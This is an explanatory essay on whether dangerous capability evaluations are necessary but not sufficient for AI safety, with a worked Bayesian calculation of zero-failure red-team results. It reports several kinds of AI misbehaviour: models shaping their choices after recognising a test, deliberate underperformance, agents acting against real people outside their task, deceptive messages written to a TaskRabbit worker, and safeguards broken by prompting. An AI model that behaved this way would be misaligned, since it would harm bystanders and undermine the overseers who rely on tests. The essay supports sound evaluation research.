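# The claim that dangerous capability evaluations are necessary but not sufficient for AI safety

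## What the position says and the terms it uses

Before releasing large AI models, the companies that build them run *dangerous capability evaluations*, which test for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers, government institutes and independent testers have tied some of their largest decisions to the results, such as whether to keep training a model, whom to let use it and how heavily to guard it. They also say openly that the tests cannot show a model to be safe. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models from the main companies, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for its results to work as a certificate, but that independent evaluations were a "critical part" of pushing companies toward better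 safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, found that evaluations cannot give total confidence in a model, "nor do researchers claim they can". In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly conceded that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

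The position is that dangerous capability evaluations are necessary but not sufficient for AI safety. Whether it is as modest as it sounds depends on what "necessary" means and on what a developer adds to the test results when they are not enough on their own.

### One evaluation, from threat to decision

In March 2026 OpenAI published a system card, a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The cybersecurity section starts with a review of past cyberattacks that did severe harm. OpenAI found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden.

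Evaluators can't test these skills on a real hospital network, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins that require a similar ability. OpenAI used three sets. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a prepared machine and retrieve a hidden "flag". In CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, it has to find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges and withheld the source code. The third set, an internal "cyber range", consists of fifteen scenarios in an emulated network. The model gets sixteen attempts at each scenario and passes if one succeeds.

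A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, fixed in a developer's policy, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. None of the three test sets measures this directly, so OpenAI also set markers on the tests, which it calls canary thresholds. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed eleven of the fifteen network scenarios and met every canary threshold. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High and apply the matching safeguards, though it said it could not be certain the model had the capability.

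### What a success shows and what a failure leaves open

A model that gets through an emulated network has shown that it can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least this much. They deny that a failure sets any upper bound.

A model may fail a dangerous capability evaluation because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluators wrote poor prompts, gave it no tools, allowed one attempt where a patient attacker would make fifty, or skipped extra training that would have brought the ability out. Trying to draw out the most a model can do is called *elicitation*, and it can affect a score more than anything else. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. The model exploited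 5% of them in the original test, which understated what it could do on this benchmark by a factor of twenty. When Google researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding (software that supplies a model with tools and lets it work in steps), it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It also cites work by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, in which changes in elicitation mattered much more than changes of model version on certain tasks. UK AISI's elicitation methods include careful prompting, fine-tuning, scaffolding and circumventing safeguards, yet it wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be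 near the most that a well-motivated actor could get from a model. Failing a test is still evidence that a model lacks a capability, and the weight of that evidence depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test.

Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, observed that a model that fails an easy test is probably safe, whereas a model that passes may not be dangerous at all. This seems to conflict with the view that passing a test is stronger evidence than failing it, but both can hold because two inferences lie between a score and a verdict. In the first, from the score to the ability, a pass is strong evidence and a failure is weak evidence. In the second, from ability on the proxy task to ability to do harm, having the ability is weak evidence of danger and lacking it is strong evidence of safety. Answering hard virology questions does not mean that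 a model can teach a layperson to grow a virus, but a model that truly cannot troubleshoot a laboratory protocol will probably be little help to somebody making a weapon.

That statement depends mainly on the word "truly". Righetti's example of a reassuring failure was a test by the science start-up FutureHouse, in which models did far worse than PhD-level researchers at troubleshooting protocols. According to a footnote in the essay, the human experts could use tools and the models could not. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes the general point that evaluations measure behaviour on specific tasks, while the safety claim concerns the absence of a capability inside the model.

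### Three readings of "necessary"

Fuel is necessary for a petrol engine to run because the engine can't run without it. It is not sufficient, because an engine with a full tank and a dead battery won't start. The position holds that running dangerous capability evaluations is likewise necessary but not sufficient for AI safety. It is less clear what "AI safety" means here, and there are at least three answers.

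"Necessary" can be read in three ways. On the *safety reading*, a model cannot be safe unless it has been tested for dangerous capabilities. On the *justification reading*, nobody is justified in calling a model safe without test results. On the *usefulness reading*, tests merely help, and a developer who skips them does worse than one who runs them.

GPT-2 is a counterexample to the safety reading, under which a model is safe only if it has been evaluated. OpenAI released the language model in 2019, years before the evaluations described above, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) uses it as its example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A test measures a model without changing it, so GPT-2's harmlessness does not depend on any test.

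GPT-2 is also a problem for the justification reading, since most people would feel entitled to call it safe on general grounds, without watching it attempt a network attack. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers of weaker models, partly allows for this by starting with preliminary evaluations that need few resources. Clymer and colleagues caution that it is difficult to rule out that later modifications, such as better scaffolding, will make a system dangerous, so an argument from a model's weakness needs a large margin of safety. GPT-2 has an enormous margin, but a general impression of weakness can't justify calling a model safe if it succeeds in eleven of fifteen simulated network attacks.

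A developer could also try to avoid the test by assuming that every model is dangerous and guarding it accordingly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, which suggests this route. It uses dangerous capability evaluations to assess whether safeguards are necessary, and red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, to assess whether they suffice. But the developer would still have to know how much danger the safeguards must hold back, and it would learn that largely by trying to misuse the model. The justification reading is therefore worth arguing about in a narrower form. Unless a model is obviously too weak to be dangerous, nobody can justify calling it safe without evidence of what it can do, and dangerous capability evaluations are the most direct source of that evidence.

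*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer who works with the campaign group ControlAI, rejects even the usefulness reading, weak as that reading looks, and argues that evaluations do net harm. The readings are easy to confuse. An institution that describes its tests as one more layer of oversight needs only the usefulness reading, while a policy that makes release depend on the results needs the justification reading.

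In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI writes that excelling on all three cyber tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to count as High. Here the phrase describes what is needed to judge a model dangerous, not what is needed for safety. This use implies, as the position does not, that a model that falls short on any one test is not High. The system card's caveats do not support that inference. They say that capture-the-flag challenges follow pre-scripted paths, that CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and that the range lacks the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, which explains only why high scores do not prove that a model is dangerous. Whether low scores show that it is not dangerous depends on OpenAI's analysis of past attacks and on how well it elicited the model's capabilities.

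### Warning and clearance

A *warning* is a test result used as a reason to add safeguards or stop, and a *clearance* is one used as a reason to proceed or to leave safeguards as they are. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI treated the cyber scores as a warning and the AI self-improvement results as a clearance. It set the High threshold for self-improvement at the level of a strong mid-career research engineer and concluded from three tests that it could "rule this out". One test used twenty real problems, each of which had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and the best score by any of the models shown was 8.33%.

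A warning can rest on a single success that the evaluators understand, and a false warning leads to some unneeded safeguards, whereas a clearance depends on a whole set of failures meaning what they appear to mean. The evaluators must have tried at least as hard as any attacker would, the proxies must cover the routes to harm, the model must not have underperformed on purpose, and nothing that users add after release may raise its capabilities to a dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs at finding dangerous uses but doubt that they can match states. UK AISI found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not rule out high scores in others. Shah and colleagues call it a "naive" argument that outsiders will fail to cause harm because the developer's own staff failed, since a bad actor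 may put in much more effort. They also say that they would typically use the evaluations for clearance, arguing that a model lacks the capability "and so no mitigations are required".

UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* denies that dangerous capability evaluations are "government safety certificates", and techUK (2024), a British trade association, described them as early warning signs rather than stamps for a safe or unsafe system. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a capability threshold sets the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead, and one of those conditions is that the model falls below the threshold. A developer that adds safeguards only above the threshold has therefore cleared every model below it, even if it says its evaluations don't certify safety.

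Clearing a model after an evaluation is sometimes reasonable. TIME reported in March 2024 that METR had given models the best prompts it could find, useful tools and further training, and that they still came nowhere near copying themselves across the internet. METR was relatively confident that such a model would not manage this after release, even if somebody made it slightly more powerful. This allowance for improvement is a *safety buffer*, the gap between the capability level at which a test triggers action and the level believed to be dangerous. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, expected her team's confidence to shrink as models improved.

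People can also decline to act on warnings. Righetti worried that models would soon match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described one remedy, the "limit eval", in which a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test would be slow and costly, but a model's success would be hard to dismiss, and designers could check cheaper tests against the test's results.

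### What is meant to make up the shortfall

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It is meant to add the reasoning that leads from a test score to a conclusion, with the assumptions written out so that critics can challenge them. *Defense in depth* means using several protections, such as trained refusals, monitoring and restricted access, so that the system stays safe if some of them fail. It is meant to add protection that still works when a test result was wrong. A *conservative default* is a rule that treats a model as dangerous when tests cannot rule the danger out. It is meant to require safeguards when test results are inconclusive.

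Each measure added to supplement capability evaluations may itself depend on them. Google DeepMind's approach, as Shah and colleagues describe it, introduces safeguards only after evaluations identify a dangerous capability, so if the evaluations missed one, the safeguards for it would be missing too. OpenAI's default for GPT-5.4 applied because the model met the canary thresholds. If poor elicitation had kept a model below all of them, there would have been no doubt to trigger the default.

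### The objection, and four questions

On one account, the position is not *falsifiable*, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. If the tests find no dangerous capability and the released model then helps somebody do serious harm, the developer can reply that it never called the tests sufficient. If the tests do find something and the safeguards added in response fail, the developer can say the same about the safeguards. If no harm follows, it can say the system worked, and if the alarm was false, it can say caution was the point. Popper, Lakatos and Duhem examined this problem for scientific theories.

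*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* adds the practical objection that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. The essay argues that companies ought to prove that their research will not kill everyone, but under evaluations, work continues until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous. Its author knew of no model that outside evaluations had blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment. If that is so, a developer can say evaluations are "not sufficient" without facing any constraint, while the tests still make its releases look respectable. Commenters answered that laws on AI do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that rules are easier to pass and enforce when working tests already exist. This is a fair reply to the charge that evaluations are useless, but it does not answer the logical complaint.

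The logical complaint is partly right. "Not sufficient" means only that a model can be dangerous even when its test results are clean. The GPT-4 Turbo figures make that very hard to deny, and no later event could overturn it. But releasing a model requires a further judgment, which can turn out to be false, that the tests and everything added to them are enough for this model in this setting. OpenAI made that judgment explicitly for GPT-5.4 when an internal advisory group found that the cyber safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

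Four questions make the judgment in each case explicit. The first is what the developer or evaluator conceded about the tests. Anyone can add a general disclaimer, but a specific one, like OpenAI's remark about its undefended range, identifies a way the conclusion could be wrong. The second is what they relied on to make up for the tests' limits, and whether it would have worked if the tests were wrong. The third is which result would have changed the decision. The GPT-5.4 system card implies that a score below one of the canary thresholds would have changed the cyber rating. If a developer can't name such a result, the test played no part in the decision. The fourth is what happened after release. A year without incident is weak evidence that the decision was right, because a dangerous model can also cause no harm for a while. A capability that the tests missed or a safeguard that failed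 is much stronger evidence that it was wrong, provided that someone had said beforehand what the tests and safeguards were supposed to achieve.

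## The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" and the concessions that followed

In May 2023, twenty-one researchers proposed a way to build tests for dangerous capabilities into AI developers' decisions. They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and policy institutes, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) called model evaluation a "necessary but not sufficient strategy for identifying and mitigating extreme risks". Governments, companies and critics have since made similar concessions about the limits of testing, but they don't all mean the same thing by "necessary", and several avoid the word.

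### Capability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable shock to the political order, such as a war between states. A model can cause such harm only if it has the ability to do so and either a person misuses that ability or the model uses it harmfully without being asked. The researchers therefore proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations check for abilities such as cyberattack, weapons acquisition, manipulation and telling a test from real use, which were among the nine they listed. Alignment evaluations measure whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully. They might check, for example, whether it resists shutdown, or whether it refuses malicious users who seek its dangerous abilities.

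"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes a rule of thumb that connects capability and alignment evaluations. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that it will behave as intended. The rule assumes the worst about users and the model's goals, but it does not allow for capability tests missing a dangerous ability. If they do, the safeguards for that ability will not be in place, a weakness shared by Google DeepMind's later approach.

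### From results to decisions

The paper's main diagram shows a workflow in which the developer's staff, outside researchers with access to the model, and independent auditors run evaluations. The results go into risk assessments, which inform or bind the developer's decisions about training, deployment and security. The developer also reports the results and the assessments to people outside the company.

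Suppose a developer planning a large training run first tests smaller models to forecast what the large one will be able to do. It repeats the tests at intervals during the run. If the results are concerning enough, it delays or pauses the run while it studies the cause, then changes its training methods or accepts a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues add in a footnote that developers should avoid promising customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, because such promises make a pause harder.

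Once the model is trained, the developer decides whether to release it and with what guardrails. The release starts small and widens as evidence of safety accumulates. Testing continues after release, since users find new applications and the developer may give the model new tools. Security measures include isolated systems, close monitoring and a rule that two people must authorize any change to a model that might have dangerous capabilities.

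In this scheme, a bad test result serves as a warning that halts a training run, and good results serve as clearance to widen access. The limitations the researchers go on to list apply almost entirely to the use of results as clearance.

### The limitations and the hazards

Shevlane and colleagues announce "at least five limitations" and then give six:

- Risk depends on the world as well as on the model. A model might later use other, newer models as tools, or society might turn out less resilient than expected.
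- Nobody can anticipate every route to extreme harm, especially with a very capable model that finds its own.
- Some properties are hard to uncover. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform much better. A model that knows it is facing a test could also behave well on purpose.
- Some abilities emerge only at larger scale, so tests on small models may not predict them.
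- The supply of outside evaluators and auditors is immature.
- People may trust the results too much and release a risky model "under a false sense of security".

The shortage of auditors weakens all testing. The other limitations could each let a dangerous model pass its tests or lead people to read too much into a pass, but they give little reason to doubt a test in which a model has visibly done something dangerous.

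The remark about models behaving well on purpose was speculative in 2023, but Anthropic now publishes figures on something close to it. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company audited Claude Mythos 5.2 by having an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states review each test transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the model's recognition that it was being tested (its *evaluation awareness*) appeared to shape a real choice, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the figure whether the audit made the model look better than it is, though it gives them reason to ask. The figure also comes from an audit of behaviour, and evaluation awareness might affect a capability test quite differently.

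The paper also describes four ways that testing can do harm. Evaluators may spread dangerous capabilities, because published results could encourage weapons programmes, test questions can serve as training data, and criminals can use the same elicitation methods. Competitors who see one another's results may rush development. Developers may train models to pass, which the researchers compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Even without training on the tests, a developer that discards the models that fail may end up selecting models that are good at appearing safe. Finally, a test may cause harm while it is running. During a test of GPT-4, evaluators used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs.

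The last hazard became much more serious in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, outside the scope of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened the controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, and by October it had resumed most of its testing. Anthropic, as Ryan reported, temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access after incidents of its own. These precautions seem right, but they may weaken the evidence, because an agent that can't reach the internet has fewer tools than a real attacker and its failures are therefore less reassuring.

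### Necessary for what?

Shevlane and colleagues call evaluation "critical" in the abstract, "necessary but not sufficient" in the discussion of limits, and "a necessary component of the governance infrastructure" in the conclusion. "Critical" could just mean very important. "Necessary" is stronger, but they apply it to identifying and mitigating risks, and to a system of governance. They don't say that an untested model is unsafe, so they don't hold the safety reading. They also mean both kinds of evaluation together, whereas the position concerns dangerous capability evaluations alone.

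The claim in "Model evaluation for extreme risks" fits the justification reading best. The paper says developers "must be able to identify" dangerous capabilities to make responsible decisions, because new models show abilities their developers did not foresee, so nobody can work out what a model can do from its training plan. This is a good argument for examining the model itself, but a weaker argument that evaluation before release is the only way to do so. Monitoring after release also reveals what a model can do, though some harm may have happened by then. The paper mentions one alternative, the theoretical study of the incentives that training gives a model, and calls evaluation "one of the main tools" for assessing risk. It doesn't argue that the other tools would fail without evaluation, though it is hard to see how a theory of incentives could be used to determine whether a model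 can troubleshoot a virology protocol.

### Institutes, critics and the law

The first government institute to do this testing claimed much less. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI called itself until February 2025, wrote that its evaluations were "not comprehensive assessments" and that the goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'". It offered companies feedback without warranting its accuracy and took no responsibility for their release decisions. It described itself as a secondary check and a "supplementary layer of oversight". This is the usefulness reading, and it commits the institute to very little, because a supplementary check can be worth having even if it misses most problems.

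The institute also wrote that "evaluations alone are not sufficient" for its mission. It proposed adding research on safer systems, including ways to explain what happens inside models and new approaches to alignment. Safeguards were not yet a strong backup to evaluations. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users could break a language model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting techniques, and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods.

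Later in 2024, UK AISI described a practical problem with its tiered testing. Quick automated tests come first, and worrying or surprising results trigger slower work by experts, which can take several weeks. The institute called it an open question how far results in one tier can stand in for those in the next, and gave false negatives in the quick tests as one way this could fail. A false negative also prevents the expert work that might have caught it. So although the institute refuses to certify models, it still clears them in a limited way within its own process when it decides that they need no closer look.

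In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that this approach was not giving the public adequate assurance. Its *Safety first?* argued that the UK institute should evaluate systems in the contexts where people use them, work alongside the regulators of each sector, and have statutory powers instead of voluntary agreements with companies. The UK institute had already said that its tests did not provide such assurance, so the two bodies disagree mainly about whether a government should accept that limit.

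The Ada Lovelace Institute's full report followed later that year. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quotes the institute's researcher Andrew Strait, who said that evaluations were "worth investing in" but should be "part of a broader AI governance toolkit". The institute wanted regulators to be able to block releases that appear unsafe, and certification schemes to support outside evaluators. Strait's wording fits the usefulness reading, but to block a release, a regulator would need more from the tests, namely evidence that holds up when a company disputes it. Such evidence is easier to get from a demonstrated danger than from an untested suspicion.

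Some of the strongest wording comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls evaluating safety "essential" for responsible development and deployment, which is the justification reading, but adds that the science of measuring AI safety is "still relatively immature". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, more modestly calls evaluations "the best tool we have". The best available tool is worth using, but it may still be inadequate, and something better could replace it.

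Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk to evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The company must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, so these duties can apply before any test has found a dangerous capability. Incident reporting and security would still help if the evaluations were wrong. Mitigation depends more on the evaluations, because a company can only mitigate risks it knows about.

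Article 55 makes evaluation a legal requirement, which does not establish that evaluation is necessary for making a model safe or showing that it is. It also lets companies evaluate their own models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them.

### Anthropic's concession concerns the other kind of test

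Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), published five months after the Shevlane paper, warned that many existing sets of tests were limited as indicators of "model capabilities or safety". The warning explicitly covers capability tests, unlike the company's better-known remark of November 2026 that a safety claim depends on its eval.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as testing a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm "rather than measuring specific capabilities". This is close to what the 2023 paper called an alignment evaluation, and the faults Anthropic describes are faults of that kind of test. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives the example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative.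 A model may refuse at first and give in after several follow-up questions, so Anthropic grades the whole conversation and fails the model for one inappropriate answer at any point. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals but would not help someone in a crisis.

The general principle surely carries over to dangerous capability evaluations, but the individual faults don't all skew the results in the same direction. One of Anthropic's worries is that test questions leak into a model's training data. A model that has memorized the answers looks safer than it is in a safety evaluation, but in a dangerous capability evaluation it looks more capable than it is, and the likely result is a false warning. Poor elicitation has the opposite effect and makes a capable model look harmless. Somebody who cites the 2026 remark as an admission about capability tests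 is probably right about the substance, but Anthropic was discussing something else.

### How far a result carries

In September 2026 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from evaluation results beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that a single model is already hard to evaluate, that giving it tools adds more sources of variation, and that having several agents work together adds still more. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, pointed to factors outside the test, such as what people use a model for and who gets access to it. He wouldn't say in general whether evaluations are sufficient, but he counted their results among the industry's best forms of evidence on safety.

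Mallen did think there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks for the sake of some long-term goal. He had just stressed how poorly results generalize, but the two views are consistent if the evidence comes from many settings and the conclusion is limited to current systems, as his was.

Some of the weakness comes from short testing periods rather than from the science. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release but received four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum testing period before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author who was then at OpenAI and now heads the nonprofit AI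 Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators and that only a legal mandate would change this.

### What could take the place of the tests

None of these bodies proposes abandoning evaluations. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who doubt that tests can ever set an upper bound on what a model can do, consider evaluations an important part of AI governance.

The newest proposal is to put evaluators inside the company. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators start from a developer's own safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, so that outsiders could understand the company's systems nearly as well as the company does. Evaluators with that access could notice if a test was badly run or staff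 ignored its result, but they would still rely on tests to find out what the model can do.

Direct limits on development come closer to a substitute for evaluations. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for legislation in a blog post titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One principle includes independent testing, and two others are limits on using AI to improve AI and measures to control the pace of development. A law could impose such limits whatever the tests showed. Amodei's plan would combine them with mandatory testing and let regulators block a model whose risks they judged unacceptable.

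### The four questions

Shevlane and colleagues conceded many specific limitations, including that models might recognize tests and that tests might harm bystanders. These concessions gave readers particular problems to look for, which a general disclaimer would not have done. The UK institute's disclaimers are broader, but it did identify the specific weakness in its tiers.

To make up for the limits of testing, the 2023 paper relies on other tools for assessing risk and on "a wider organisational dedication to safety". Dedication is hard to check from outside. Gradual release and monitoring are more reliable because they can catch a danger that the tests missed, at least when the harm starts small and somebody notices it. The very strong controls on highly dangerous models can't make up for a missed danger in this way, because they depend on the capability tests.

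Shevlane and colleagues wrote that "sufficiently concerning" results should delay or pause a training run, but they did not specify which results would qualify, so companies had to write their own thresholds. The UK institute does not decide whether models are released, so its results matter only as far as a developer chooses to act on them.

Later events have confirmed several of the paper's warnings about the tests, but they don't show whether the tests are necessary. Evidence on that would have to come from a developer that kept a powerful model safe without first measuring its capabilities, and none of these bodies has proposed trying this.

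## What a test with no failures proves: a worked calculation

Suppose a developer sends a model 520 requests for harmful help, scores every reply, and finds none harmful. Companies publish results like this as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much such a result should change a reader's opinion. The answer depends mostly on how rare the harm is, so the same 520 harmless replies can be strong evidence about one kind of harm and almost none about another.

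A clean result in these tests means that the model gave no harmful reply. The arithmetic applies only partly to dangerous capability evaluations, where a clean result means that the model didn't complete the task.

### Deriving the likelihood ratio

In this calculation, a tester has one of two models but doesn't know which. The dangerous model gives a harmful reply to a share p of such requests, and the acceptable one does so half as often. Kaur chose half because safety reports most often claim a reduction of that size.

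The dangerous model answers a single request harmlessly with probability 1 − p. If its replies are independent, it answers n requests harmlessly with probability (1 − p)^n. For the acceptable model the figure is (1 − p/2)^n. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

By Bayes' rule, the tester multiplies the odds that the model is the dangerous one by this ratio. The odds fall close to 0 if the ratio is near 0 and stay the same if it is 1.

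When p is small, the ratio is close to e^(−np/2), where np/2 is how many more harmful replies we expect from the dangerous model than from the acceptable one. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the dangerous model should give about five harmful replies to 520 requests and the acceptable one between two and three, so getting none is evidence that the model is the acceptable one. At 1 in 10,000, the expected numbers are 0.05 and 0.03, so either model would almost certainly give none.

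The table gives results for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited public set of adversarial prompts. The fourth column is for a reader who thought the two models equally likely before the test.

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Chance that it gives 520 clean replies | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability that the model is dangerous, down from 50% | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.01 |
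|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 44% | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 49% | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | just under 50% | 921,028 |

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that received a million such requests would give about a hundred harmful replies.

A developer can also make a weaker claim, whatever the true rate is. A clean result on 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate for prompts like these, because a model with a rate of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, would get through all 520 cleanly only 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Doctors and engineers have used this reasoning for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed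 in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Kaur claims no new mathematics, only the consequence for the design of AI tests.

### What the cost of a mistake adds

How small the ratio must be to justify release depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If a regulator thinks releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, release has the lower expected loss only if the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 100 or less. Starting from even odds, that requires a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

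Both figures assume that a mistaken release is a hundred times as bad as a delay, so the difference between them comes entirely from the rarity of the harm. The number of prompts needed grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. If the regulator thought a mistaken release was a million times as bad as a delay, the 915 prompts would become about 2,740, only three times as many. Catastrophic harms are therefore hard to test for in this way more because even a dangerous model may produce them very rarely than because of their size.

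The starting odds matter too. A developer who starts at 10 to 1 in favour of its model needs only 458 prompts at 1 in 100, while a critic who starts at 10 to 1 against it needs about 1,370. The formula can't be used to determine whose starting odds are right, but it lets them see that they disagree about the prior and not about the test.

Kaur finds that seven of the eight public test sets in the paper are large enough for common harms. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, 299 clean prompts keep the chance of passing a dangerous model below 5%, and those seven sets have at least that many. For rarer harms, testing is much less useful. If 100,000 prompts is the most that anyone can run, a clean result can't halve the odds when the rate is below roughly 1 in 72,000. Kaur advises relying on other evidence for these harms instead of asking for larger benchmarks. The paper does not claim that help with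 biological or chemical weapons falls in this range, since nobody has good measurements of the rates. This makes the formula hard to use in practice, because the required number of prompts depends on a rate that the test is partly meant to discover.

### Why 520 prompts may count for fewer

These figures hold only if the 520 replies are independent. Benchmarks often contain families of prompts that paraphrase one another, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. With ten prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The number of failures can also be unclear. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.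 Kaur points out that this leaves out the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

The prompts must also resemble the requests the model will receive in use, or the result puts no upper limit on the harm rate there. When Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Because those queries came from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble attackers' requests, which matter most for severe harm.

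In the paper's calculation, at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 520 clean replies carry 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful one. But at that rate even the acceptable model should give two or three harmful replies, so, as Kaur notes, seeing only one is also evidence that the model is acceptable. The result therefore doesn't refute the view that a warning can rest on one success while a clearance needs a whole set of failures. A clean result outweighs a harmful reply that points to danger only when the harm rate is roughly between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. For rarer harms the single harmful reply is the stronger evidence, by a factor of about 26 at 1 in 10,000.

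### A sharper test needs few repetitions

The derivation also works without a fixed list of prompts if p and p/2 are replaced with the rates at which a procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model and from an acceptable one. Kaur considers an expert campaign that would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Three failed campaigns give 1/729, which is stronger evidence than the regulator with the hundredfold cost demanded. A benchmark aimed at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to match one failed campaign.

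A campaign counts as one trial however many messages the expert sends, because each message depends on the replies to the earlier ones. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. Kaur thinks counting messages as trials is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

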